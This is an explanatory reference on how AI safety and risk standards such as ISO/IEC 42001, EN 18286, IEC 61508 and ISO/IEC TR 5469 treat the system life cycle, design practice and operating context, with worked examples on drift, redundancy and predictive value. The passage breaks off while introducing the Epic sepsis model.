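# What AI safety and risk standards cover: life cycle, design practice, operating context and human interaction

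## What is an AI safety or risk standard, and what does its scope decide?

An AI safety or risk standard is a document in which a standards body sets out how organisations should identify, reduce and monitor the dangers of AI systems, such as those that sort job applications, score exams or guide surgical robots. Companies use these standards to organise their work, and buyers write them into contracts. In the European Union, a company can also use some of them to show that it meets its duties under the 2024 AI Act.

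In the drafting rules for their committees, ISO/IEC (2021) define a standard as a document that sets out rules or guidance for repeated use, settled by consensus among its drafters and approved by a recognised body. Consensus and approval separate a standard from a company's internal policy or a researcher's checklist, however good the checklist. An ISO or IEC standard is not binding by itself, but a law or contract that refers to it can make it binding.

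### Who writes them

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, brings national standards bodies together and publishes standards on almost every subject. IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission, does the same for electrical and electronic technology. Their joint committee on AI, SC 42, wrote ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI inside an organisation. IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is a professional society that also publishes standards. NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a US government agency. Its AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023 is voluntary guidance, not an ISO-style standard, but organisations use it for the same purpose. CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, and their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards that support the AI Act. Sector bodies write standards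 for one industry, as SAE International does for vehicles.

NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024) separates "horizontal" standards, which apply across sectors, from "vertical" ones, which meet the needs of a single sector. NIST expects that sectors will often have to clarify and adjust the horizontal ones. This limits horizontal standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, because a committee writing for banks, hospitals and railways at once is badly placed to specify a safe caseload for a nurse.

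### How to read one

Clause 1 of every ISO or IEC document is a mandatory scope. It states the subject, the limits and, where a reader might assume otherwise, the exclusions. It may not contain requirements, so readers can easily skip it, but it determines how much the document must cover. ISO/IEC ask documents to be complete only "within the limits specified by their scope". A committee whose scope is data quality can therefore leave out the people who will read the system's outputs and still produce a complete document under the drafting rules.

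The scope also determines whose conduct the standard covers. According to the abstract in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, the European quality management standard EN 18286 is for organisations that provide AI systems. It does not cover a hospital that only buys such a system, or the hospital's decisions about who works with the system and how many cases they handle in an hour.

After the scope, the verbs show what a standard requires. "Shall" marks a requirement, which ISO/IEC define as objectively verifiable criteria that an organisation has to meet without deviation to claim conformance. "Should" marks a recommendation, a course of action that the committee thinks particularly suitable but that a conforming organisation can skip. "May" gives permission and "can" states a possibility. ISO/IEC reserve "must" for constraints from outside the document, so it does not mark a requirement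 of the standard. Their example is that buildings in Japan must resist earthquakes.

Whether a sentence is a requirement depends as much on where it appears in the document as on its verb. Notes and examples are not allowed to contain requirements, and the document has to be usable without them. Normative annexes are part of what an organisation has to meet, while informative annexes give help and background. An informative annex can contain "shall" sentences, for instance in an optional test method, but an organisation can ignore them and still conform. If a committee writes that a product "shall conform to" another standard, the relevant content of that standard also becomes a requirement. If the committee only recommends the other standard, the reference goes in the bibliography, so an ergonomics standard that appears only in the bibliography of an AI standard adds no requirements.

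ISO and IEC also publish Technical Reports, which are not allowed to contain requirements, recommendations or permissions, so nobody can conform to one, whatever its scope.

A requirement can specify a design, a result or a process. ISO/IEC prefer performance requirements, which specify a result and leave the means open. In their example of a table, a design requirement would demand four wooden legs, while a performance requirement would set the stability and strength the table must have when tested. They also tell drafters to leave out the manufacturing process in most cases and test the finished product, though for some products, such as pressure vessels, the manufacturing itself may need to be inspected. A process requirement specifies what people must do, such as assess the risks, keep a log or review the design before release.

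Even so, another ISO/IEC drafting rule pushes AI committees towards process requirements, because it allows only requirements that can be verified. It bans phrases such as "sufficiently strong" and forbids specifying a product's reliability if no known test can confirm it in a reasonably short time. An auditor can quickly verify that a company has a written risk assessment, but verifying that a tired clerk will notice an AI system's wrong recommendation takes an experiment. Where no agreed experiment exists, the committee can leave the matter out, make it a recommendation, or require documentation about it. In 2024, NIST judged that risk-based management of AI systems was ready for standards, but listed the design of human-AI interaction among the topics that still needed significant foundational work.

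Disclosure is a possible alternative to exhaustive performance requirements. For complex items, ISO and IEC let drafters require the supplier to provide a list of performance figures instead, but they rule this out for health and safety.

Finally, a standard may address an organisation or a product. ISO/IEC 42001 is one of a family of management system standards, which cover how an organisation sets policies, assigns responsibilities and reviews its own work. ISO/IEC's *Annex SL* (2021) gives the whole family the same clause numbers, titles and core definitions, whether the subject is AI or the environment. A certificate under such a standard is evidence of how a company runs itself, and weaker evidence about any one system it sells. In a webinar, BSI (2026), the British national standards body, contrasted ISO/IEC 42001, which has process-level requirements and controls that the organisation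 selects, with the AI Act's article on quality management, which calls for design, verification and validation of each AI system.

### Hazard, harm, risk and the people involved

Harm is injury, damage or loss, and a hazard is anything that could cause it. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. *Article 3*, the AI Act's list of terms on the European Commission's website, defines risk the same way. The list doesn't define harm or hazard, but its definition of a "serious incident" suggests the range of harms involved. That definition covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of the law on fundamental rights. A hiring tool, for example, can breach fundamental rights without any physical contact with people.

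Suppose a hospital tool gives 2 in every 1,000 emergency patients a dangerously low priority score. The wrong score is the hazard, and the harm occurs when a patient gets worse in the waiting room. In a quiet department, nurses catch nine in ten wrong scores and miss 0.2 per 1,000 patients. In a crowded one, they catch four in ten and miss 1.2 per 1,000. If the harm is equally severe in both places, the same software carries six times the risk in the crowded department.

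Four roles divide up the responsibility and the exposure:

- The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name.
- The deployer uses it under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. Here that is the hospital.
- The user is the person who works with the output, in this case the nurse. The Act's list does not define this role.
- The affected person is anyone on whom the output has an effect. The patient may never learn that the tool exists.

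One organisation can hold more than one role, as a hospital does when it builds its own tool and then uses it.

The provider also defines the system's intended purpose, which under the Act includes the specific context and conditions of use stated in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. This is the main way a provider's duties extend to the place of use. A provider that writes "for trained triage nurses" has narrowed the purpose, but the hospital decides whether trained nurses actually use the system. The Act does have a term for predictable departures from the intended purpose, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which covers misuse that may result from foreseeable human behaviour.

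### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

According to the European Ombudsman, EU product legislation since 1985 has set only "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to European standards. A harmonised standard is one that the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that, for the AI Act, the Commission reviews the published standard against the Act and, if satisfied, submits it for citation in the Official Journal, the EU's register of legal acts.

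Once a standard is cited, a system that conforms to it has a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume at the outset that the system meets the legal duties in question. The standard stays voluntary, and a provider can prove compliance another way. Most providers will probably prefer the presumption, since they would otherwise have to argue from the text of the law alone.

The presumption holds only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations", according to the Act's text as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*. If a cited standard on human oversight covered only the stop button, a provider that followed it would have the presumption for the stop button, but would have to show by other means that its overseers could understand the system and spot its errors. The scope of a harmonised standard therefore has legal as well as technical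 consequences, and a gap in the standard does not reduce the provider's legal duties.

These standards are late. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, which it later extended to August 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed both deadlines. By October 2026, only EN 18286 had become a harmonised standard for the Act (Digital Policy Alert dates its citation to 14 October), and the rest were still in development.

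The delay moved the law. The duties at stake are those for "high-risk" systems, a category for which the European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives everyday examples such as CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the legislators gave missing standards and late national authorities as reasons to postpone them. The current dates are:

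- 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists in its Annex III, recruitment and credit scoring among them
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices

A high-risk system already on the market before the new duties start to apply to it is generally exempt from them until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

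### Three considerations and four levels of coverage

A standard on AI risk can cover hundreds of topics, but three relate most directly to whether a system is safe once people depend on it.

Design practice covers how the provider specifies the system, builds it and makes it safe, including whether to use AI for the task at all. Operating context is the place, tasks, workload, surrounding equipment and organisation in which the system runs. Human interaction is how people notice, interpret and act on what the system presents, which is studied in the field of human factors, or ergonomics. In the hospital example, the tool's error rate comes from design practice and the crowding is part of the operating context. The share of errors the nurses catch falls under human interaction but also depends on the crowding, and the three usually overlap in this way.

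A standard can "cover" one of these topics with a sentence in a note or a pass mark in a test, so simply saying that it covers the topic can mislead. This reference therefore uses its own four-step scale, shown below. No standards body grades documents this way. The examples use invented wording for a system that recommends whether to refuse a benefit claim.

| Coverage level | Invented wording on human review | What an organisation has to do to conform |
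|---|---|---|
| Absent | None | Nothing |
| Advisory | "A person should review refusals." | Nothing, though it has had the advice |
| Required process | "The provider shall establish and document a procedure for human review of refusals." | Write the procedure and show an auditor that it exists |
| Required with a testable criterion | "In a trial with at least 30 trained reviewers, each handling 40 cases a day, reviewers shall correct at least 90% of the wrong refusals placed among the cases." | Run the trial and reach the figure |

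For the claimant, the step from the third level to the fourth may matter more than the step from the second to the third, where "should" becomes "shall". A procedure that gives each reviewer ten seconds per case satisfies the third wording. Notes and informative annexes count as advisory, whatever verbs they contain. A sentence such as "the provider shall ensure appropriate human review" works at best as a required process because it contains no criterion, though it sounds stronger than anything in the table except the last row. It also breaks ISO/IEC's own rule on verifiability.

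The scale measures only how firm a requirement is, and a firm requirement can still be a poor one if the committee chooses a bad threshold. For some matters, such as whether to use AI at all, a required process may be the most that anyone can sensibly ask for. A firm requirement also applies only within the standard's scope. Under the fourth wording, a provider can pass the trial at 40 cases a day, and a benefits office that the standard does not cover can then give its reviewers 80.

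## Which stages of a system's life do standards cover, and what do they say about design?

SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, has published two accounts of an AI system's life cycle. One is in ISO/IEC 22989, which is mainly a vocabulary. The catalogue summary in iTeh Standards' *Information technology* lists the stages as inception, design and development, verification and validation, deployment, operation and monitoring, continuous validation, and retirement. The standard's own diagram adds re-evaluation, in which the organisation reviews the system's performance and may revise its goals or requirements. Verification checks that the system meets its specification, and validation checks that the specification suits the purpose.

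ISO/IEC 5338, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system life cycle processes* (2023), divides an AI system's life cycle into 33 processes, from acquiring the system to disposing of it. The final draft sorted them into three types. Generic processes come unchanged from two older engineering standards, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288 for systems and 12207 for software. Modified processes are adapted from those standards for AI. AI-specific processes are new, and the technical ones are knowledge acquisition, AI data engineering and continuous validation.

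All three concern what goes into a model or whether it still works. This fits the committee's description of AI, in which a machine learning model gets its behaviour from data instead of from a programmer, its outputs are probabilistic, and its performance can decay in ways the organisation can measure. Design received much less attention. In the published edition, AI data engineering takes up about three pages, while system architecture, design definition and system analysis together fit on one. An organisation that follows ISO/IEC 5338 therefore takes most of its design method from ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, which applies to all kinds of engineered systems.

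### What the two main standards require at each stage

ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 impose duties at these stages in different ways. The main clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 require an organisation to assess the risks of its AI systems and their consequences for individuals and societies. Most of the standard's content on design, testing and operation is in Annex A, a list of 38 controls. The organisation compares its measures with the list and writes a "statement of applicability" justifying the inclusion or omission of each control. It could leave out the control on verification and validation and still get a certificate if the auditor accepted its reasons.

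EN 18286 doesn't let providers choose controls this way. Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* explains that the European standard is not allowed to leave arbitrary decisions to the provider, such as which controls to select from a list. He adds that in May 2024 the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for AI, signalled that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the Act's final text. JTC 21, the European committee on AI standards, wrote a new standard instead. In the July 2026 BSI webinar *EN 18286*, Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026) listed what ISO/IEC 42001 lacks for the Act's purposes: a compliance strategy that includes conformity assessment, serious incident reporting, and communication with authorities.

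The final text of EN 18286 is for sale, but an earlier draft is free to read. That draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), was open to national standards bodies for comment and a vote between October 2025 and January 2026. The table compares the draft with the published ISO/IEC 42001. "If selected" means the organisation can leave out the control if it justifies doing so.

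| Stage | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286, October 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | Impact assessment: required process. Recording why the organisation is building the system: advisory | Stating the intended purpose (8.3): required process. Deciding whether to use AI: absent |
| Design and development | Documented requirements and design: required process, if selected | Requirements, specifications and reviews (8.3): required process |
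| Verification and validation | Defined measures and criteria: required process, if selected | Test plans with acceptance limits (8.4): required process |
| Deployment | Deployment plan: required process, if selected | Instructions for use and version tracking (8.7, 9.1): required process |
| Operation and monitoring | Monitoring, repairs, updates and support: required process, if selected | Monitoring (9.4): required process. Incident reports (9.5): required with a testable criterion |
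| Continuous validation, re-evaluation and changes | Control of planned changes: required process | Validation after release and change review (8.4, 9.3): required process. Documenting pre-planned changes (9.3): advisory at most |
| Retirement | No control of its own: absent | Disposal of data (8.5): required process. The rest: almost entirely absent |

Only one entry in the table reaches the fourth level. Clause 9.5 requires a provider to report a serious incident involving critical infrastructure within two days, a death within ten, and any other serious incident within fifteen. These are the only numerical limits in the draft, and they come from the AI Act. They govern how quickly a provider reports harm to the authorities and set no requirement for how well the system works.

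### EN 18286 in detail

The draft of EN 18286 defines quality as the set of characteristics that fulfil regulatory requirements, including the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. ISO 9000, the general vocabulary for quality management, counts customers' needs towards quality. The draft's definition brings in the interests of people who are not the provider's customers, such as someone rejected by a hiring tool. However, a feature that would make the system safer does not count towards quality under the draft if no regulation requires it.

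Clause 8.4 requires the provider to write test plans and procedures suited to the system's intended purpose and to foreseeable misuse. The plans must contain "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results, and describe the test conditions so that others can reproduce them. The provider must complete validation before the system goes on the market, then continue validating it at a frequency the provider chooses.

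The provider also chooses the limits, although by Smith's account it may not choose its controls from a list. Suppose two companies sell exam-scoring software. One accepts a wrong grade in 2% of scripts and the other in 12%, and both meet their own limits. An auditor could argue that 12% is not appropriate to the purpose, or that it falls short of best practice, which the draft also mentions, but could not cite a figure in the standard.

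On the scale used here, clause 8.4 is therefore a required process, although a strong one. Setting a written limit before the test makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that a disappointing result was good enough.

Human oversight gets less attention. Clause 8.3 of the draft requires the provider to determine each system's requirements for oversight, along with those for accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, transparency, data governance and record-keeping. All of these requirements must be complete, unambiguous, free of conflict and possible to verify or validate. A requirement that the operator can stop the system with one button would be unambiguous and verifiable. It is harder to verify that the operator will notice in time that the system needs stopping, and the draft gives no method for doing so. JTC 21 has assigned the details of oversight to a separate standard, prEN 18229-1.

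The provisions on consulting affected people are weaker still. Under clauses 8.3 and 8.4, the provider "should consider" consulting interested parties on fundamental rights. This is only a recommendation, so a provider that never considered consulting them would still conform. Annex A, which is informative and therefore not binding, describes a thorough procedure in which the provider maps the groups at risk, sets objectives, chooses a method suited to the groups' age and accessibility needs, and reports back to them. It advises starting before design begins.

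The draft's strongest wording on consultation, "it is essential to consult workers and workers' representatives", appears in an example about systems that recruit or manage workers. An example cannot contain a requirement, so this wording is not binding. Clause 8.2 does contain a requirement, but only to consider the need to involve deployers and affected persons, "if applicable". A provider could probably satisfy it with a file note concluding that there was no need.

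Annex ZA of the draft shows which parts of the AI Act the standard covers, and so where a presumption of conformity can arise:

- The first sentence of Article 11(1), on drawing up technical documentation
- Article 17(1), on the quality management system, including all its points from (a) to (m)
- Article 72, on monitoring after the system is on the market

Point (g) of Article 17(1), on risk management, is covered only if the provider uses a risk management system that complies with Article 9. The annex marks Article 17(2), which makes implementation proportionate to the provider's size, as "not covered". It does not list Articles 9, 10 and 12 to 15 as covered. These contain the Act's substantive duties on risk, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Certification under EN 18286 therefore does not give a provider a presumption that its system meets the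 human oversight requirements.

CEN and CENELEC adopted the final text on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, and the Commission cited it in October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The published edition keeps the draft's overall structure. BSI's *What is this standard BS EN 18286:2026* lists the same subjects, from inception to post-market monitoring, and the consultation on fundamental rights. But BSI's summary puts the primary focus on providers of high-risk systems, while the October draft referred to organizations that provide AI systems. Naderi and colleagues cite a second note to the definition of "provider", absent in October, that supports the narrower reading. They also refer to clauses 7.4, 8.9 and 9.7, which the October draft does not have, so the later text is numbered differently in places. The exact verbs may have changed too, so anyone preparing for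 an audit needs the published edition.

### Whether to build the system at all

The inception requirements in the draft of EN 18286 start after the provider has made the main decision, whether to develop an AI system at all. The requirement that "The provider shall determine the intended purpose of the AI system" presupposes that there will be one. Annex A mentions that consultation can lead a provider to modify the purpose or add safety measures, but it does not mention dropping the project.

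ISO/IEC 42001 goes slightly further by recommending, in its guidance on system requirements, that the organisation document why it is developing the system, for example because of a business case, a customer's request or government policy. A sentence saying that a customer asked for it would be enough. The main clauses require an impact assessment. An honest assessment could lead the organisation to end a project, but the standard sets no level of impact at which it must do so.

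ISO/IEC 5338 may have the best coverage, through a "business or mission analysis" process it takes from ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288. In this process, an organisation defines its problem and compares broad classes of solution, which can include changing how people work, before it chooses one. The final draft of ISO/IEC 5338 also warns that the novelty of AI can produce overconfidence and enthusiasm that ignore the risks, but this warning is in an explanatory passage and imposes no requirement.

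Aiha Nguyen, of the research institute Data & Society, raised the same issue at a US workshop in June 2024. According to the proceedings, *Safety in Context* (National Academies, 2025), she cautioned against assuming that adopting AI is always beneficial, even when an organisation does it well. She said that a non-technical solution would solve the problem in some cases, and suggested that organisations weigh such solutions alongside AI. She also described a New York City chatbot that was meant to help businesses understand the law but gave them wrong information, which put employees and renters at risk. The people harmed would have had to find out which law the business was breaking and file a complaint themselves. Better testing might have caught the errors, but a provider could also have asked at inception whether plain written guidance and a staffed telephone line would be enough.

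### Changes and maintenance after release

At the same workshop, Missy Cummings of George Mason University called maintenance a major and often overlooked AI risk. Organisations have to keep updating their systems, which means cleaning and organising new data. She connected this with the reuse of AI tools in new places, and argued that nobody should assume a system developed for one context will work in another. Her example was Cruise, which brought its self-driving cars to San Francisco without training them enough on articulated buses, which have a flexible joint in the middle. One of its cars crashed into such a bus in 2023.

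A system can get worse even if nobody changes it. Suppose a model that reads scanned invoices gets 20% of handwritten ones wrong and about 3.3% of printed ones. If a tenth of the invoices are handwritten, its overall error rate is 5%. If the company then wins a group of customers who write by hand, and the handwritten share rises to four tenths, the overall error rate doubles to about 10% (0.6 × 3.3% + 0.4 × 20%). ISO/IEC call this kind of shift in the inputs "data drift", and a change in what the right output would be "concept drift".

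Clause 9.4 of the EN 18286 draft is the relevant one for the invoice problem, where the inputs changed but the AI system did not. Clause 9.3 probably would not catch the problem, because it concerns changes to the system. Clause 9.4 requires the provider to monitor the system from release until nobody uses it, and to define in its procedures what counts as a breach, including, where applicable, gradual shifts in performance. The provider again picks the threshold. If the provider cannot monitor the system without the deployer's help, it must include appropriate monitoring requirements in the instructions for use where they are necessary to mitigate risk, but the standard does not bind the deployer to follow them.

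Clause 8.7 requires the instructions for use to state what routine maintenance the system needs, how often and how much. This may be the most useful sentence in the draft for Cummings's concern, since a buyer can see the schedule and compare it with a competitor's. A provider could still conform by writing "annual review".

Clause 9.3 requires the provider to identify, document and review every change to the software itself, intended or not, and to check that the risks remain acceptable. It matters whether a change is a "substantial modification", meaning that the provider did not foresee it in the original conformity assessment and that it affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. For example, a robotaxi company whose stated purpose was "driving on urban roads" could move to a city with different buses without altering that purpose.

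Under Article 43 of the AI Act, providers of systems that keep learning can also plan changes in advance so that the changes do not count as substantial, but only if the technical documentation includes them. The draft gives little firm guidance on such changes, even though they can make a model behave differently from the version that passed the tests. It describes a good plan as covering the expected effect on performance, the data and test methods, the acceptance limits, and the cumulative impact of several changes, but nearly all of this is worded with "can", which is weaker than a recommendation. It does recommend telling users about the changes, but only for providers that choose to mention the procedure in their instructions.

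### Retirement

The EN 18286 draft defines "life cycle" as running from inception through retirement, but it has few requirements for retirement. Clause 8.5 requires a mechanism for destroying or archiving data when a system goes out of service, and providers must keep documents for at least the system's lifetime. No clause covers ordinary withdrawal, in which the provider ends support for a product that met every requirement.

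Other documents give retirement more prominence. iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 8183:2024* describes a data life cycle standard that separates retiring the data (stage 9) from disposing of the system (stage 10). The Australian Government's *AI system lifecycle* makes "retire" one of its three top-level stages, alongside "discover" and "operate".

Standards on retiring a system neglect the deployer more than the data. For example, a lender that has used a credit-scoring system for eight years may have let its human analysts go. If the provider then withdraws the system, the lender has no one who can assess a loan, and applicants are subject to whatever replacement it can buy quickly. Requiring the provider to give notice, or to describe a fallback in the instructions for use, would reduce this risk, but the draft of EN 18286 contains neither requirement.

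### Design first, warnings last

ISO/IEC Guide 51 gives standards committees a method for dealing with safety, and it has a definite view of what good design looks like. It sets out three steps in order of priority:

1. Make the design inherently safe, by removing the hazard or reducing it at the source.
2. Add guards and protective devices against the hazards that remain.
3. Give users information about the risks that are still left, such as warnings and instructions.

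The steps are ordered by how much they rely on human behaviour, from least to most. On a paper cutter, for example, a blade that fingers cannot reach protects everyone, including people who have never read the manual. A removable shield protects people until somebody removes it. A label saying "keep fingers clear" depends on each user reading it, remembering it and not being in a hurry.

For AI, the first step could mean narrowing the task, preventing the system from acting on its own, or not using AI. An input filter or an automatic shutdown belongs to the second step, and instructions belong to the third. Human oversight is hard to classify because a reviewer works like a protective device only when given enough time and information to catch errors. Otherwise, stating that a human reviews every decision is closer to a warning label, which belongs to the third step.

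Article 9(5) of the AI Act sets an order similar to Guide 51's three steps. Providers must eliminate or reduce risks through design and development as far as technically feasible, then mitigate the risks they cannot eliminate, and then give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The draft of EN 18286 cites Guide 51 for its definition of "hazard" but does not repeat the three steps. Its clause 8.1 requires a risk management system and notes that prEN 18228, a separate draft on risk management, can be used for it. A provider using EN 18286 alone would have a procedure for writing and checking requirements, but no instruction to prefer safer design over more user documentation.

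### How functional safety treats AI

Engineers in the chemical, rail and machinery industries can draw on the stricter tradition of functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment working correctly when needed, as when a sensor and valve shut down an overheating boiler. IEC 61508 is the basic standard for electrical, electronic and programmable systems that perform such safety functions. Its approach to faults has shaped many industries, though human factors specialists have criticised its treatment of the people who operate these systems.

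IEC 61508 assigns each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. For a function that rarely operates, SIL 2 allows an average of between 1 failure in 1,000 and 1 in 100 of the times it has to act. SIL 4 allows between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. Engineers can calculate these figures for hardware because it fails randomly, with parts such as relays wearing out at rates that manufacturers can measure.

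Software faults are systematic rather than the result of wear. Each has a definite cause, such as a wrong specification or a coding mistake, and leads to the same failure whenever the same conditions occur. Only a change to the design, or to the process that produced it, can remove the fault. A neural network that mistakes a wet road for open water has a systematic fault, although its errors look random because wet roads turn up at unpredictable times.

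The difference matters most for backups. Suppose a relay fails on 1 in 1,000 occasions, and an engineer adds a second relay that fails independently. The probability that both fail is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. But if a vision model misses 1 in 1,000 pedestrians and the engineer adds a second copy that processes the same image, the second copy misses every pedestrian that the first misses, so the failure rate stays at 1 in 1,000. Two models with different designs and training data would do better, but they may still miss some of the same pedestrians, so the engineer cannot just multiply their failure rates.

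Testing also has limits. If a system fails with probability *p* on each occasion, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that *p* is below 1 in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 tests in a row without a failure, or about 300,000 to show that it is below 1 in 100,000. The result holds only for the mix of situations in the tests, so it can't be relied on if the system is used in a new city or with a new group of patients.

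IEC 61508 controls systematic faults through the development process. Its tables grade techniques for specification, design, coding and testing from "highly recommended" to "not recommended", depending on the safety integrity level (SIL). One entry in the software part of the 2010 edition covers AI-based fault correction, with no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1 and a grade of "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above. A developer who wants to use it anyway must explain why and agree this with the assessor. The entry doesn't cover other uses of machine learning, but engineers have long read it as a general discouragement.

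ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 Technical Report, replaced this general discouragement with finer distinctions. It first sorts systems by how the AI relates to the safety function. The examples below are invented and involve a driverless train in a depot.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and able to make its decisions automatically | A neural network decides when to apply the emergency brake |
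| A2 | Part of the safety system, but unable to make its decisions automatically | A model looks for signs of wear in the brake circuit |
| B1 | A development tool only, and the function it helps to develop can make decisions automatically | A model generates the braking logic, which engineers then install |
| B2 | A development tool only, and no automated decision is possible | A model suggests extra test cases to the engineers |
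| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | An AI route planner influences how often the emergency brake has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it, because of adequate separation | A model writes the passenger announcements |

The report then sorts the technology itself into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology using existing functional safety standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but engineers can identify further methods that reduce the risk as much as necessary. For Class III, they can't identify such methods. A small model whose every path an engineer can inspect might be in Class I, while a large neural network would be in Class II at best. The level and class together determine how much work is needed. For example, the report allows a Class III model to write the announcements but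 offers no adequate way to use one to control the brake.

This makes TR 5469 more useful for design than most AI standards, because it gives engineers a reason to change the architecture. If a team can't show that its neural network brakes reliably, it can add a simple conventional sensor that stops the train whenever anything is within 20 metres, regardless of the network's output. The sensor then performs the safety function, and the network moves from level A1 towards C. Guide 51 would also support this change.

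TR 5469 is a Technical Report, so it contains nothing that a company could conform to. Its follow-up, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was planned in three parts: requirements, guidance and examples. A Technical Specification may contain requirements, so TS 22440 can make the report's distinctions binding on companies that claim conformity. It is still limited to functional safety, where someone could be physically hurt. Hiring tools and credit scores have no emergency brake or anything comparable.

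### IEEE 7000 and its limits

IEEE 7000, published in 2021, starts from values instead of faults. It describes a five-part model process for addressing ethical concerns during design, and the final draft of ISO/IEC 5338 refers readers to it for that purpose. First, the team explores how and where the system will operate and who has a stake in it. Second, it identifies the values at risk, such as privacy or dignity, and ranks them using several ethical theories, so that the ranking does not depend only on adding up harms and benefits. Third, it turns the ranked values into ethical requirements, and then into system requirements. Fourth, it treats failure to meet those requirements as a risk and chooses design measures to control it. The fifth part, a transparency process, runs alongside the others so that outsiders can see what the team decided and why.

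IEEE 7000 improves on EN 18286 by making it possible to trace an ethical objection raised at the start into the design. But it still requires a process, and it does not list acceptable designs or guarantee an ethical product. Two teams can follow it faithfully, rank the values differently and build systems that treat people very differently.

A company could follow a good process and still sell a badly designed system. Suppose its software ranks applicants for warehouse jobs by analysing their video interviews, although the jobs require a forklift licence and availability for night shifts. The company records the intended purpose as "ranking applicants for warehouse work". Before testing, it decides that the system may wrongly reject no more than 10% of qualified applicants. In a careful, reproducible test, the system wrongly rejects 8%. The company records the result, writes clear instructions,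 and sets up monitoring and a complaints channel. An auditor checking the system against clauses 8.3, 8.4, 8.7 and 9.4 of the EN 18286 draft could find no problems.

In a year with 6,000 qualified applicants, the video system turns away 480. A web form with two questions, about the licence and the shifts, might lose 60, or 1%, through typing errors. The poor decision was to analyse videos at all, and the provider made it before the standard's first requirement took effect. Validation doesn't help, because it tests the system against its purpose, and the provider had already written "ranking" into that purpose. Article 9 of the AI Act might require improvements to the video system, but it also refers to the design and development of the AI system, so a web form is not an obvious way to meet it. Under IEEE 7000, applicants might have objected early on, but the team could have recorded the objection,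 ranked efficiency higher and carried on.

Even so, the case for process standards is stronger than this example suggests. A committee writing for every sector can't set one error limit for both fall detectors and exam scoring, and any limit it did set would soon look too lax or too strict. Smith lists technology neutrality and the balance between flexibility and prescription among the difficulties in drafting EN 18286. A process also produces evidence. The warehouse company had to write down its 10% limit, which might not exist without the standard, so a customer, a regulator or a trade union can ask why it accepted 10%.

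Experience in functional safety also supports process standards. No test can show that complex software is free of systematic faults, so much of the available protection comes from controlling how people build it. IEC 61508 has been based on that idea for decades, and an AI committee that chooses process requirements is not necessarily avoiding the hard work.

IEC 61508 ties its development process to a target safety integrity level (SIL). A higher SIL calls for stricter techniques, and an assessor can see when a developer has skipped one. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 lets the provider choose the target, the techniques and the pass mark, subject to general wording on best practice and the intended purpose. The other European standards may fill some of these gaps, particularly on risk, accuracy and oversight, once JTC 21 finishes them.

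## Do standards cover the setting in which a system operates?

Under the October 2025 draft of EN 18286, a provider chooses its own pass mark and has considerable control over where and on whom it tests the system. The choice of setting can matter more than the pass mark, because a detector with the same error rates can be useful in one building and a nuisance in another.

### How the setting changes the value of an alarm

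A hypothetical detector for a serious infection flags 90% of infected patients (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 90% of uninfected patients unflagged (its specificity). A hospital first installs it in a unit where 20% of patients have the infection. Out of 1,000 patients, 200 are infected, and the detector flags 180 of them. It also flags 80 of the 800 uninfected patients. So 180 of its 260 alarms, or about 69%, are correct.

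The hospital then extends the detector, with its software unchanged, to wards where only 2% of patients are infected. Out of 1,000 patients, it now flags 18 of the 20 who are infected and 98 of the 980 who are not, so only about 16% of its alarms are correct.

Statisticians call the share of alarms that are right the positive predictive value (PPV). It depends on the prevalence, the share of cases that are positive:

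PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

In the wards, the share of positive results that are correct is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.098), or about 16%. To reach 69% there, the provider would have to raise the specificity from 90% to about 99.2%. A brochure advertising "90% sensitivity and 90% specificity" is accurate for both places, and in both the system would pass a standard that requires tests of the software alone.

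This calculation optimistically assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same. They can also change from place to place, for example because one hospital's patients arrive sicker or its staff record vital signs more often.

### The Epic sepsis model

Both effects appeared in a product that hundreds of US hospitals use. Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, built a model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs start to fail. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the first version on their hospital's records. The test covered 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019, during which the model had calculated a score every 15 minutes. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 stays, or about 7%.

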